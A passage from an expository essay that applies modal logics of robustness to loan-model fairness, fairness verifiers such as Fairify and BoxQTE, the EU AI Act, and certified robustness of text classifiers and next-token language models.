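| Carol | no | yes | yes | true | true | true |
| Dan | yes | yes | yes | true | true | true |

Alice and Bob form one group, and Carol and Dan form another. Bob gets a loan but his counterpart Alice does not, so neither his loan nor her refusal is robust. Carol and Dan both get loans, but the full rule is still false at their states because U ranges over all applicants.

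If one half of the rule fails, so does the other, because a group with mixed decisions contains someone with a loan and someone without. So it is enough to check p_loan → [N]p_loan everywhere. Checking one label was not enough under the non-uniform reading of the digit classifier, where one label could be robust while another was not.

Liu and Lorini call Alice's refusal biased because ¬p_loan ∧ ¬[N]¬p_loan is true at her state, which means the model refuses her, but not robustly. The formula has the same form as p2 ∧ ¬□p2, which described a digit whose classification an attacker could change.

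Liu and Lorini also define a contrastive explanation of a decision. This is a set of the applicant's features where changing all of them would change the decision, but changing only some of them would not. The refusal of Alice's loan has two contrastive explanations, that she is not male and that she does not own property. Liu and Lorini prove that a decision is biased if and only if it has a contrastive explanation made up entirely of protected features. Alice's first explanation involves only her gender, which is protected, so the refusal is biased and she can complain about it. She might also be able to change the decision by acquiring property.

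### Nearly the same income

Real applicants are almost never identical outside the protected attributes. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) includes a relaxed definition of fairness that allows comparisons between people who are nearly identical. Under this definition, a man and a woman who get different decisions can count as evidence of bias even if, for example, their ages differ by five years.

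Global robustness can fail when a decision depends on such a feature. Suppose a model grants loans to people who earn at least 30,000 a year and ignores everything else. Two applicants now count as similar if their incomes differ by less than 1,000 and they match in all other non-protected features. The model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns 29,500 but grants one to a similar applicant who earns 30,000, so p_loan is not globally robust.

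Moving the cut-off does not help. Suppose 21 otherwise identical applicants have incomes of 25,000, 25,500 and so on up to 35,000, so that each is similar to the next. If p_loan is globally robust and the person on 35,000 gets a loan, the person on 34,500 must get one too, then the person on 34,000, and after twenty steps the person on 25,000. The chain can be extended to any income, so the model has to make the same decision at every income. This is Theorem 1 again, with income in place of brightness.

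Biswas and Rajan count a pair only if the two people also differ in a protected attribute. This doesn't stop the chain, which can alternate between men and women. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) point out in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* that, with such a tolerance, violations are inevitable if the decision boundary depends on a continuous feature.

#### Confident decisions only

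Following Athavale and colleagues, they require the same decision for similar applicants only if the model is confident about at least one of them. For a model that outputs a probability, they measure confidence as the probability it assigns to its decision. This requirement stops the chain, as it did for the digit classifier.

When the concern is discrimination, however, a confidence threshold exempts borderline applicants, whose gender is most likely to change the decision. Suppose a model estimates a 50% chance of repayment at an income of 30,000, and the estimate rises by two percentage points with every 1,000 of income. The model also adds three points for men, and grants a loan if the result is above 50%. At an income of 29,000, a man is estimated at 51% and gets a loan, while an otherwise identical woman is estimated at 48% and is refused. If the rule covers only decisions made with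 more than 60% confidence, it ignores both decisions and the model passes. A sensible rule would apply the strict comparison at every level of confidence to applicants who differ only in gender, and use the confidence threshold only for applicants whose incomes differ.

#### Similar probabilities

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had proposed another way out in 2012, in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their model assigns each applicant a probability of getting a loan and then draws the decision at random. If P(x) is the probability for applicant x, and d(x, y) measures how different two applicants are for the purpose at hand, fairness requires

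|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Suppose d is the difference in income divided by 10,000. People whose incomes differ by 500 may then differ by at most five percentage points in their chance of a loan. The chance can rise from 0% at an income of 25,000 to 50% at 30,000 and 100% at 35,000, in twenty steps of five points. The chain that forced one decision on everybody no longer does so, because each step allows a small change and the changes add up.

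Here the decision itself is random. In Hornischer's probabilistic reading, the probability is instead the weight given to each neighbouring state, and the model may still decide every case with certainty. One can approximate the condition with new atoms, such as r50 for "the chance of a loan is at least 50%". If □ ranges over incomes less than 1,000 apart, r50 → □r40 must hold in every state, and so must the corresponding formula at every other level. None of these formulas has the form φ → □φ, so they do not make the model trivial.

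The drawback is that two people who both earn 30,000 may get different decisions by pure chance, which many would find harder to accept than a cut-off. The proposal also leaves most of the moral question to the choice of d, because someone has to decide how much a difference of 500 in income, or a year's gap in employment, should matter. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set the measure.

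### The wrong comparison

Even the strict relation, which compares only identical applicants, can miss discrimination. If a bank deletes the gender column from its data, every applicant is similar only to herself, so any model passes. The model may still treat men and women very differently, because other features can stand in for gender. A gap in employment often reflects a period of childcare, and an address can reveal a good deal about ethnicity. Such features could be added to the protected ones, as Liu and Lorini do with living in the city centre. This makes the groups larger and the rule stricter, but it would also stop the model from using features like employment history, which are relevant to whether someone can repay.

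Changing only a person's gender may also produce a record that matches no real person. Much fairness research uses Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. One column records a person's place in the household, with "husband" and "wife" among the possible values. If a tester changes only the entry for sex, a husband becomes a female husband. The data contain hardly any female husbands for the model to learn from, so its decisions about them are weak evidence of how it treats women.

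Liu and Lorini let the modeller leave out impossible combinations, and give the example of a pregnant man. Suppose a model refuses every pregnant applicant. With pregnant men left out, a pregnant woman has no male counterpart, so refusing her counts as robust and the model passes. Most people would call this discrimination by gender. Leaving out unrealistic digits could make a label robust in the same way.

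#### The causal reply

*Counterfactual Fairness*, a 2017 paper by Matt Kusner and colleagues, defines a decision about a woman's loan as fair if she would have had the same chance of getting it had she been a man in the same underlying circumstances. Whatever gender influences, such as occupation or income, changes along with it in this comparison. One of the paper's examples is an insurer that charges more for red cars. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one ethnic group, who do not drive more aggressively than others. The insurer then overcharges that group, although it never uses ethnicity to set prices.

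The modal framework can accommodate this if a state records the underlying circumstances and the protected attribute, which together determine the features. Two states are similar if they have the same circumstances. Similarity is again an equivalence relation, and fairness again requires triviality. But the groups of similar states are different, so the verdict on particular models changes too.

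Suppose discrimination at work lowers every woman's pay by 4,000 a year, so a woman who earns 27,000 would have earned 31,000 as a man. Under this assumption, two lending rules give the following results.

| Rule | Woman on 27,000 | Man on 27,000 | Man on 31,000 | Same decision for identical applicants? | Same decision for causal counterparts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan from 30,000 for everyone | refused | refused | granted | yes | no |
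| Loan from 30,000 for men and 26,000 for women | granted | refused | granted | no | yes |

Each rule passes one test and fails the other. Requiring a rule to pass both brings back the collapse. A woman on 31,000 must get the same decision as a man on 31,000, who must get the same decision as a woman on 27,000, who must get the same decision as a man on 27,000, and so on down in steps of 4,000. No income cut-off can therefore pass both tests. The bank has to choose between the two relations, and it cannot use the logic to make that choice.

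The causal relation also needs a causal model, which the data alone can't determine. Someone who attributes women's lower incomes to discrimination will choose different counterparts from someone who attributes them to free choices, and their causal models may fit the same data equally well. The strict relation is cruder, but anyone with access to the loan model can test it.

### Changes that should matter

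Someone who makes a digit slightly thicker wants the classifier to keep its answer, but someone who pays off a debt and applies for a loan again wants the answer to change. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun et al., 2019) defines recourse as an applicant's ability to obtain a different decision by changing her circumstances. Hornischer mentions a typical case, the explanation that someone would have received the loan had she earned 10,000 more, but he treats it as a task for future logics rather than a limit on robustness.

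Liu and Lorini's operator can express recourse. If F is the set of features that an applicant cannot change, then ¬p_loan → ¬[F]¬p_loan means that anyone the model refuses could get a loan by changing other features. This is true of Alice, who could get the loan by buying property. If the bank required her refusal to be robust under changes in property, buying property could not help her. Because □ is useful for gender but harmful for property, somebody has to decide which features it should cover before the logic can be used to describe fairness.

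For some features, the relation should run in only one direction. Liu and colleagues formalise such a rule for legal precedent. If a court has decided for the plaintiff, it must do so again in any case with all the same factors in the plaintiff's favour and no new ones against. For loans, one could let □ range over all applicants with the same or a higher income and otherwise identical features. Then p_loan → □p_loan means that anyone who gets a loan would still get it with a higher income.

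A cut-off at 30,000 satisfies this rule. A chain that starts at 35,000 can only go up, so it never reaches 25,000. The behaviour is also not trivial, because at 25,000 ◇p_loan is true and □p_loan is false. By the no-go theorem, one of the four principles must therefore fail, and Countermodels does. The model refuses some applicants, but none of them robustly, since each would get a loan with a high enough income. Losing Countermodels was a drawback of avoiding triviality for the digit classifier, but here it is a simple form of recourse. A useful version would also have to exclude raises that nobody could realistically get.

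However, applicants can exploit recourse. Once people know how a bank decides, some will adjust their features to suit, and Hornischer lists this among the things a model should ideally withstand. An applicant should benefit from earning 500 more but not from merely reporting 500 more. If a state contains only the reported features, both changes are moves between the same two states, so no similarity relation can distinguish them. The states would also have to include the applicant's true income, which is not an input to the model.

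### What verifiers can establish

Checking a loan model for discrimination is a global task because the applicant may have any features. It is easier than the corresponding task for images in that the model has fewer input features. Zhao and colleagues work with 13 features in Adult and 20 in German Credit, a dataset of good and bad credit risks, while a small image of a digit has 784 pixels. The strict relation also avoids the need to choose an ε.

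Fairify, a program by Biswas and Rajan, gives two copies of a network inputs that differ only in protected features, then searches for a pair that gets different decisions. It finds such a pair, proves that none exists, or runs out of time without an answer. The number of cases makes the search difficult. Each neuron in these networks outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A solver has to consider both possibilities, so n neurons produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

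Fairify cuts this down by dividing the possible applicants into smaller regions. Within a region, say a narrow range of ages and working hours, many neurons always output zero, so the program can remove them without changing any decision there. To show that the whole model is fair, Fairify must find a proof for every region, while a counterexample in any region shows that the model is unfair. The developer can also see which regions contain unfair decisions. She can restrict the search further, for instance to salespeople who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week.

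Biswas and Rajan tested Fairify on 25 networks, some from a public website for sharing models and some from earlier research. A standard solver could not settle within days whether these networks were fair, whereas Fairify settled most of its queries within an hour. To settle some queries, it also removes neurons that are almost always inactive. The proof then holds only for the reduced network, so a bank that wants the guarantee has to use that network instead of the original.

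An outside auditor usually cannot look inside the network. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* represents what she knows by the set of all classifiers that fit the answers seen so far. She knows something about the model only if it is true of every classifier in the set. Suppose she submits applications from Alice and Bob, who differ only in gender. If the answers differ, every remaining classifier discriminates, so she knows that the model does. If the answers are the same, she has ruled out discrimination only for the group of applicants who share Alice's and Bob's other features. With 20 yes-or-no features besides gender, there are more than a million such groups, and until she has checked every group, some classifier in her set may still discriminate.

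#### From one counterexample to a percentage

A single counterexample doesn't show whether violations are rare or affect half of all applicants, so Zhao and colleagues estimate how common they are. They study tree ensembles, which practitioners often prefer to neural networks for tables of data. A tree ensemble combines many small decision trees, each of which checks a few facts about the applicant and outputs a number. The sum of these numbers determines the decision.

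Their example uses three decision trees to judge applicants by income, race and age. For an applicant with an income of 500, a race coded as 1 and an age of 40, the trees output 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72. A standard formula converts the sum, 2.27, into a probability of about 91%, and the applicant gets the loan. Everyone with an income from 300 up to 600, a race coded below 2 and an age below 50 follows the same path through each tree and gets the same result. The verifier can therefore treat them as one box and compare boxes instead of individual applicants.

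The three trees produce at most 24 boxes. Zhao and colleagues' experiments use 50 trees with up to three questions in a row, which gives up to 8⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) combinations of answers, although many of these contradict one another. Their program, BoxQTE, therefore reports a range for the share of the space of applicants that is free of violations, and the range narrows as the program examines more boxes. Suppose it has examined boxes that make up two thirds of the space and found violations for a tenth of the applicants in them. Then between 60% and about 93% of the whole space is free of violations. Earlier methods, which Zhao and colleagues adapted from neural networks, could provide only the lower figure.

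These percentages describe possible applicants, not real ones. BoxQTE gives each combination of features the same weight, so an applicant recorded as a husband and female counts as much as one recorded as a husband and male. A low percentage may reflect unfair treatment of many people, or odd behaviour on combinations of features that no real person has.

*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports tests of networks that had undergone ordinary training, which aims only at accuracy. On census data, 96.80% of the instances satisfied individual fairness. On data about law students the figure was 25.60%, so the decision depended on protected attributes for about three quarters of the instances. The paper proposes starting with networks that are provably fair before training, and Fairify confirmed this fairness for every dataset. That alone is a modest achievement, since a network that gives everyone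 the same answer is also fair. It is harder to keep the network fair while it learns to tell good risks from bad ones.

A model trained on the decisions of biased loan officers can pass all these tests and still repeat their bias. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) tests for this by changing a few suspect labels in the training data and checking whether the decision about a given person would change. In Hornischer's terms, a state is an applicant together with a training set, and similar states have the same applicant and slightly different labels. This works as a test of local robustness, which concerns single decisions. A global version would fail like the one for income, because changing one label at a time can turn any set of labels into any other.

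### The legal duty

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and their providers must guard against deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment systems.

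The article sets no distance within which a decision has to stay the same. This is sensible, because a fixed tolerance for income, applied to every applicant, would rule out any income cut-off. Its robustness requirement is also different from a ban on treating otherwise identical applicants differently because of gender. A bank's model could pass a verifier of individual fairness and still change its decision because of a typing error in the income field.

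## A text classifier with fixed labels

A review classifier reads a film review and labels it positive or negative. Like the digit classifier, it picks from a short fixed list, so the atoms are simple. p_pos means that the model labels the text positive, and p_neg means that it labels the text negative. The states are now texts, which change by at least a word (or a letter) at a time, with nothing halfway between "good" and "bad", whereas an image of a 1 can be faded into a 7 in steps as small as one likes.

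### Counting changed words

The obvious counterpart of pixel distance is the number of words that someone has to replace, add or delete to turn one text into another. By this measure, "The film was good" and "The film was bad" are at distance 1.

On the non-uniform reading, □φ is true at a text if φ is true at every text within some distance above zero. We can choose 0.5, and since no other text is that close, each text is similar only to itself and □φ is equivalent to φ. Every behaviour is then globally robust, even that of a classifier whose fixed labels were chosen by coin toss. The four principles behind the no-go theorem all hold. Countermodels failed for images on this reading, but here any text at which φ is false is a robust countermodel. The theorem's triviality result therefore applies, but it rules nothing out because each text is its own cluster.

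A different distance would not help. A classifier with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length can accept only finitely many texts. Under any distance, some pair of these texts is the closest, and a radius of half the distance between them isolates every text. Pichler and Tagliaferri note that, in general, "robustly φ" is equivalent to φ if every set of states is open. Stored images technically have the same problem, since their brightness also comes in fixed steps. But those steps approximate a continuous brightness, for which the non-uniform reading makes sense, whereas word choices do not approximate anything continuous.

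On the uniform reading with ε = 1.5, two texts are similar if they are one word apart. One can turn any text into any other by deleting its words one at a time and then adding the other's words the same way. All texts therefore form one cluster, and by Theorem 1 a globally robust label applies to every text or to none. Leaving out unrealistic texts, such as "the was", may break some of these chains. But "The film was good" and "The film was bad" are both realistic, and a classifier with globally robust labels must still treat them alike. Changing ε doesn't help, because □ is empty when ε is 1 or below, and any ε above 1 links "good" to "bad".

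This is worse than the situation with digits. In the 500-step chain from a clear 1 to a clear 7, the label changed among images that people also find hard to read. Here it has to change between two neighbouring texts that people find easy to classify. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoided triviality by requiring robustness only for confident answers, but a good classifier is confident about both of these reviews. Letting it abstain doesn't help either, because that would mean abstaining on some of the clearest cases.

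The probabilistic reading works better for texts than for images. Suppose the measure at "The film was good" gives this text a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6 to texts with one word replaced at random, with each of the four words equally likely to be replaced. Suppose also that half the replacements for "good" make the review negative, that no other replacement does, and that the classifier is always right. The label positive then has a probability of 92.5% at "The film was good" and, by the same reasoning, 7.5% at "The film was bad". With a τ of 0.7, both texts have their labels robustly, even though they are neighbours. Images do not allow such a jump, because the probability of a label passes through one half near the boundary.

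◇p_pos and □p_pos have the same truth value at both texts, so the formula for triviality is true, but its truth no longer guarantees that neighbours have the same label. On this reading, ◇p_pos means only that the label has a probability of at least 0.3.

As with images, the drawback is that rare changes hardly count. In a review of a hundred words whose sentiment depends on a single "not", changes to that word have a total probability of 0.6%, so □p_pos is true however the classifier labels the review without the "not". Changing one word can change a classifier's label. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that correctly labelled a review negative when it contained "I've finally found a movie worse than", but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

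### Synonyms, meanings and added text

Counting replaced words treats every replacement alike. Several relations instead specify, in different ways, which changes should not affect the label. The table shows what happens under each if both labels are globally robust.

| A text t is similar to s if | Symmetric? | Transitive? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| t differs from s by at most one word | yes | no | all texts get the same label |
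| t swaps words of s for listed synonyms | not always | no | "good" and "bad" may get the same label |
| t means the same as s | yes | yes | texts with the same meaning get the same label |
| t is s or continues s | no | yes | all texts get the same label |

#### Listed synonyms

Hornischer suggests synonymy as the similarity relation for language models, and a list of synonyms is the simplest way to implement it. Jia and colleagues made their list from word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers. Words used in similar contexts usually get similar vectors. That would put "good" close to "bad", so they used vectors that keep opposites apart. Each word's synonyms are its eight nearest neighbours, minus any that are too far away.

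Jia and colleagues then asked whether a model could be made robust by treating all neighbouring words as the same word. They grouped each word with its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 (nearly two fifths) ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This relation is far too strict for those words, because the model would have to treat them all as the same word. Another 24,389 words, about half the vocabulary, had no neighbours, so the relation places no constraint on them.

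This is the same kind of chain as the one from the 1 to the 7, but with changes of word instead of brightness. The chain holds even if similarity goes only one way. "Nice" could be among the eight words nearest to "pleasant" without the reverse being true, but if both labels are globally robust, a text has to have the same label as every text similar to it, so the direction makes no difference. Jia and colleagues also use a language model to exclude replacements that make a sentence implausible, which may break some of the chains in an actual review.

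Their main remedy is to allow only one replacement per word, always from the neighbours of the original word. An earlier attack by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues changed words one at a time and could replace the same word repeatedly, so the meaning drifted. Under the stricter rule, □p_pos must be true at the positive reviews that people wrote, but it need not be true at the altered copies. This stops the drift by giving up global robustness. Dreossi and colleagues did much the same for images by defining one set of inputs where an attack may start and another set that it may use.

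#### Sameness of meaning

Sameness of meaning is an equivalence relation, so a chain of texts that each mean the same as the next cannot lead to a text with a different meaning. As with loan applicants, the texts fall into separate groups, and triviality requires all texts in a group to get the same label. A review classifier should meet this requirement, because its label should depend on a review's meaning, not its wording.

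The relation can also link texts that are far apart in word-level distance. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) compare "the movie was good" with "an enjoyable thriller". The two express much the same opinion but share no words, so they are at distance 4, while "good" and "bad" are at distance 1.

Strictly, though, these two texts differ in meaning, since only one says that the film is a thriller. Very few pairs of texts have strictly the same meaning, so a relation limited to such pairs constrains the classifier little. If the relation also includes texts with nearly the same meaning, it is no longer transitive. Small changes can then lead from "superb" to "very good", "good", "decent", "passable", "mediocre" and "poor", with each step arguably keeping nearly the same meaning.

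One could instead call two reviews similar if both are favourable or both unfavourable. If both labels are globally robust under this relation, the classifier is always right, always wrong, always positive or always negative. Robustness is then nearly the same as accuracy, and nobody can check it without already knowing the correct label for every text. Tramèr and colleagues found the same circularity with images, where a perfect measure of distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

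#### Added text

Spammers sometimes append harmless sentences to a message to get it past a filter. In the relation that models this attack, t is similar to s if t is s itself or s with text added to the end. Then □φ is true of s if φ is true of s and stays true whatever text is appended.

This relation also yields a topology. A set of texts is open if it contains every continuation of each text in it. The empty set and the set of all texts are open, and so are all unions and intersections of open sets. The smallest open set containing s consists of s and its continuations, so □φ is true at s exactly when φ is true throughout some open set containing s. This is the topological form of the non-uniform reading, which was empty when distance counted changed words but isn't empty here. An accurate classifier labels "The film was good" positive and "The film was good until the dreadful second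 half" negative, so p_pos is true at the first text and □p_pos is false there. The earlier reading was empty because distances were measured between finitely many points, not because the points were texts.

Theorem 1 does not apply, because chains lead only from shorter texts to longer ones. Suppose a filter flags every message that contains a certain fraudulent link. If p_spam means that the filter flags the message, then p_spam → □p_spam is true everywhere, although the filter lets many messages through. The label "not spam" isn't globally robust and shouldn't be, since anyone can add the link to an innocent message. If both labels had to be globally robust, every text would get the same label as the empty text, because every text continues the empty text.

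If messages can be of any length, Countermodels fails for p_spam. No message is robustly unflagged, just as nobody in the income example was robustly refused a loan when the relation ranged over rising incomes.

### When the label has to change

A classifier that calls every review positive satisfies p_pos → □p_pos under any similarity relation. We want invariance, but we also want the label to change when the meaning does. Tramèr and colleagues showed with altered digits that training for invariance can make a classifier worse at changing its label when it should.

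For reviews, negation is the clearest case. Let □ₙφ mean that φ is true at every negated version of a text. The classifier should then satisfy both p_pos → □ₙp_neg and p_neg → □ₙp_pos, which the constant classifier does not. Neither formula has the form φ → □φ, so the triviality theorems do not apply. Together they imply p_pos → □ₙ□ₙp_pos, so a second negation restores the original label, as in "It is false that the film wasn't good".

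La Malfa and Kwiatkowska criticise researchers in language processing on three grounds for taking over the definition of robustness from images. Under the usual form of this definition, a classifier is robust at a text if it gives the same label to every vector within ε of the text's embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model.

Almost all of those vectors correspond to no word, so a classifier may label every real text in the region correctly and still fail the test because of a point that represents no text. One can restrict the definition to vectors that represent words, but it still covers only replacements and deletions of single words. If a classifier passes at "the movie was good", it may also handle "the film was nice", but we can't conclude anything about "an enjoyable thriller". Nearby words may also require different labels, since many embeddings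 place "good" close to "bad". Robust training may then teach the model to ignore the word that determines the correct label.

#### Semantic robustness

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska assume an oracle to determine which changes should count. An oracle is a fixed procedure that decides whether a text has a stated property. Theirs decides whether a text judges a film and whether the judgement is favourable. It never makes a mistake, and it rejects texts outside the task, such as a recipe. A linguistic rule turns a text into a set of new texts, all of which the oracle accepts. One such rule, shallow negation, turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film" but excludes double negations.

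A model is semantically robust to a rule at a given text if its average accuracy on the new texts is at most τ below its accuracy on the task as a whole. Here τ is a tolerance, not the threshold of the probabilistic reading. If the model gets 90% of ordinary reviews right and τ is 0.05, it has to get at least 85% of the negated versions right.

The modal language can express something close to this with an atom c for "the model's label agrees with the oracle". Hornischer's atoms do not include c, because c describes more than the model's behaviour. The formula c → □c covers both synonym swaps, after which the label has to stay the same, and negations, after which it has to switch. Since the formula has the form φ → □φ, Theorem 1 applies if the rules connect all texts, and the model must then be right on every text or on none. This kind of triviality is desirable for correctness, unlike for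 other behaviours, but no real classifier achieves it. A realistic requirement uses average accuracy over the new texts, which turns the □ in □c into a probabilistic □ with those texts as the neighbours and the required accuracy as the threshold.

#### Experiments with negation and sarcasm

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained four kinds of small network, each with about 40,000 parameters, on a standard set of sentences from film reviews. They also tested BERT, a much larger language model pretrained on a large body of text. They created the test examples by filling in templates whose correct labels they had fixed in advance. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the figure for each kind of small network is an average over 20 networks.

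| Model | Ordinary test | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 90 | 40 | 47 | 51 |
| Convolutional | 91 | 40 | 50 | 47 |
| LSTM | 91 | 48 | 51 | 56 |
| Self-attention | 90 | 48 | 55 | 52 |
| BERT | 90 | 79 | 70 | 84–85 |

All five models have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but the small networks do worse than chance on negation. A model that reacts to "boring" and ignores "not" would produce this pattern. Further training on sentences with negation raised accuracy on negation to 64% for the LSTM, a network that reads words in order, and to 60% for the self-attention network, but hardly helped the other two small networks.

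They then tested networks trained with the kind of robust training used for image classifiers, which aims to keep the label constant within a small region of the embedding space. After this training, fully connected networks still scored 39% or 42% on negation, depending on the size of the region, and their score on mixed sentiment fell from 47% to below 30%. They conclude that classical robustness does not bring semantic robustness. This is fair for the fully connected networks. The convolutional networks did improve on negation with the smaller region, but only from 38% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

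The templates are somewhat suspect too. One of them produces "This horror movie is not extremely boring" and labels it positive, which many readers would dispute. On negated sentences collected by other researchers, the ordinary fully connected networks scored 63%, compared with 40% on the templates, and BERT scored 86%, compared with 79%. The size of the failure therefore depends a good deal on who serves as the oracle. On the other researchers' sentences, BERT kept its lead only for negation. The fully connected networks matched it on sarcasm, at 71%, and beat it on mixed sentiment, by 70% to 60%. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that BERT's strengths come more from its earlier training on plain text than from its depth.

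### How a certificate works

A successful attack shows that a classifier is not robust at a review, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is. In the IMDB film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the allowed synonyms produce a median of 10³¹ versions per review, too many to try. A certificate covers them all with one calculation, called interval bound propagation.

Suppose the classifier represents each word by two numbers, x and y, and labels a review "positive" if the score 2x − y is above 0.4. The review is the single word "good", which an attacker may replace with "nice" or "fine".

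| Word | x | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| nice | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| fine | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

1. Find the lowest and highest value of each number among the allowed words. Here x lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and y between 0.2 and 0.5. These limits form a box that contains all three words.
2. Work out the lowest score that any point in the box could have. Since x raises the score and y lowers it, take the lowest x and the highest y, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.
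3. Compare this with the cut-off. Because 0.5 is above 0.4, every allowed word gets the label positive, so □p_pos is true at this review.

In a real network with many layers, the calculation repeats the second step for each neuron, using the limits from the previous layer. A longer review has one box for each word. The limits grow with the number of words, but the amount of calculation does not grow with the number of combinations.

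If the cut-off were 0.6, all three words would still get the label positive, but the certificate would fail because its bound of 0.5 is below the cut-off. That bound comes from the corner of the box where x and y are both 0.5, and no allowed word is there. This illustrates the first objection of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska. A successful certificate is always right, but a certificate may fail simply because the box includes too much space that contains no allowed words.

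With ordinary training, the empty space makes certificates almost useless. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the worst score in the box on the correct side, starting with small boxes and enlarging them as training went on. Training also adjusted the word vectors so that boxes fit them more tightly. Here are the results for their convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| Training | Correct under attack | Certified correct |
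|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered copies | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With boxes | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that the classifier gets right in every allowed version lies between the two figures in each row, because the attack may have missed some errors and the certificate may have failed to verify some reviews that the classifier does get right. The two figures are nearly equal for the last network. That network classified 81% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 89% for the network with ordinary training. Most of the last network's remaining robustness errors were on reviews where its confidence was already low before any alteration, so a requirement restricted to confident answers would suit this relation much better than it suits single-word edits.

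These results date from 2019. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reported certified accuracies of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on customer reviews of businesses from Yelp. It also found that Jia and colleagues' method could not certify BERT, because the limits widen exponentially with the number of layers until they no longer exclude anything.

For large models, researchers mostly use randomised smoothing instead. They make thousands of copies of a text with random replacements, run the classifier on each, and output the majority label. Two similar texts produce many of the same copies, so if the majority is large enough, no allowed replacement can change it. A label with high enough probability across the random copies of one text is therefore guaranteed at all similar texts, which connects the probabilistic reading with the uniform one. But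 the guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original classifier, and it has a small chance of being wrong because the probability is estimated from a sample.

Synonym chains also cause problems for a smoothing method called SAFER. According to the 2022 paper, SAFER has to link many unrelated words to become robust, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%.

By 2024, researchers had certified models with up to about a million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by passing bounds through the network, and models with up to about a billion by smoothing, according to *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

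### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues pay more attention to what is being certified. The task they chose, recognising when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, has legal consequences, whereas most earlier work certified judgements of films, where little depends on the answer. Some proposed laws would require a chatbot to answer this question truthfully, and people can phrase it in many ways. The dataset contains 6,800 examples, including 680 ambiguous ones that are counted as real questions as a precaution.

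Casadio and colleagues use an existing language model to turn each sentence into one vector, which a small network with about 10,000 parameters then labels. A verifier checks whether the network gives the same label throughout a region around the vector. Because the vectors fill a continuous, connected space, Theorem 1 rules out a useful global guarantee, so the researchers report the share of chosen regions that the verifier can certify.

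Most vectors in such a region, however, correspond to no sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. If the region is a small ball around a sentence's vector, the verifier usually succeeds, but the ball may contain no other sentence. In that case, the certificate shows only that the network gives the sentence the label that it gives it. This is the empty □ of ε = 0.5 again, but it takes more computation to establish. A larger ball contains some rephrasings, but the verifier fails more often.

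They get better results by starting from rephrasings of a sentence, some produced by simple rules for typing errors and word changes and some by a language model. They embed all the rephrasings, draw a box around the resulting vectors and rotate it to fit more closely. These boxes were easier to certify than balls and more likely to contain rephrasings not used to draw them. Part of the gain came from a better size and part from the shape. Training the network against the worst points in the boxes helped further, and helped more than training against the worst points in balls.

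A box is less useful when it contains sentences that differ in meaning from the original. One question in the dataset is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". Vicuna, a language model, rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", dropping the question of whether the other party is human. If the embedding puts this sentence inside the box, a successful certificate guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong. Such errors are hard to find by inspecting the box, because there is no general way to turn a vector back into a sentence. Casadio and colleagues therefore propose measuring how often sentences with the wrong meaning fall inside certified regions, and publishing that figure alongside the share of regions certified.

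## A language model's next word and short answers

Hornischer treats a language model that predicts the next word in the same way as the review classifier, although the model has tens of thousands of labels rather than two. The prompt "The sun is" is a state, and p_shining is true there if the model continues the prompt with "shining".

### One class per token

Language models split text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains 30,000 to 150,000 of them. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Under greedy choice, the program outputs the token with the highest score, adds it to the prompt and repeats.

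The digit classifier also outputs whichever of its ten labels has the highest score. A greedy model that outputs one token is therefore formally a classifier with one class per token, and the definitions of local and global robustness apply to it unchanged. (If the vocabulary splits "shining" into two tokens, p_shining describes two greedy steps instead of one.)

The theorems also apply here. As with reviews, if prompts one word apart count as similar, a model that is globally robust for every token has to continue "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" with the same word. If prompts count as similar only when they mean the same thing, only synonymous prompts have to get the same next word.

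Even this can be too strict. When a classifier gives different labels to two pictures of the same digit, at least one label is wrong. But if a language model continues "The sun is" with "shining" and "Right now, the sun is" with "bright", both continuations are fine, yet p_shining → □p_shining is false at the first prompt.

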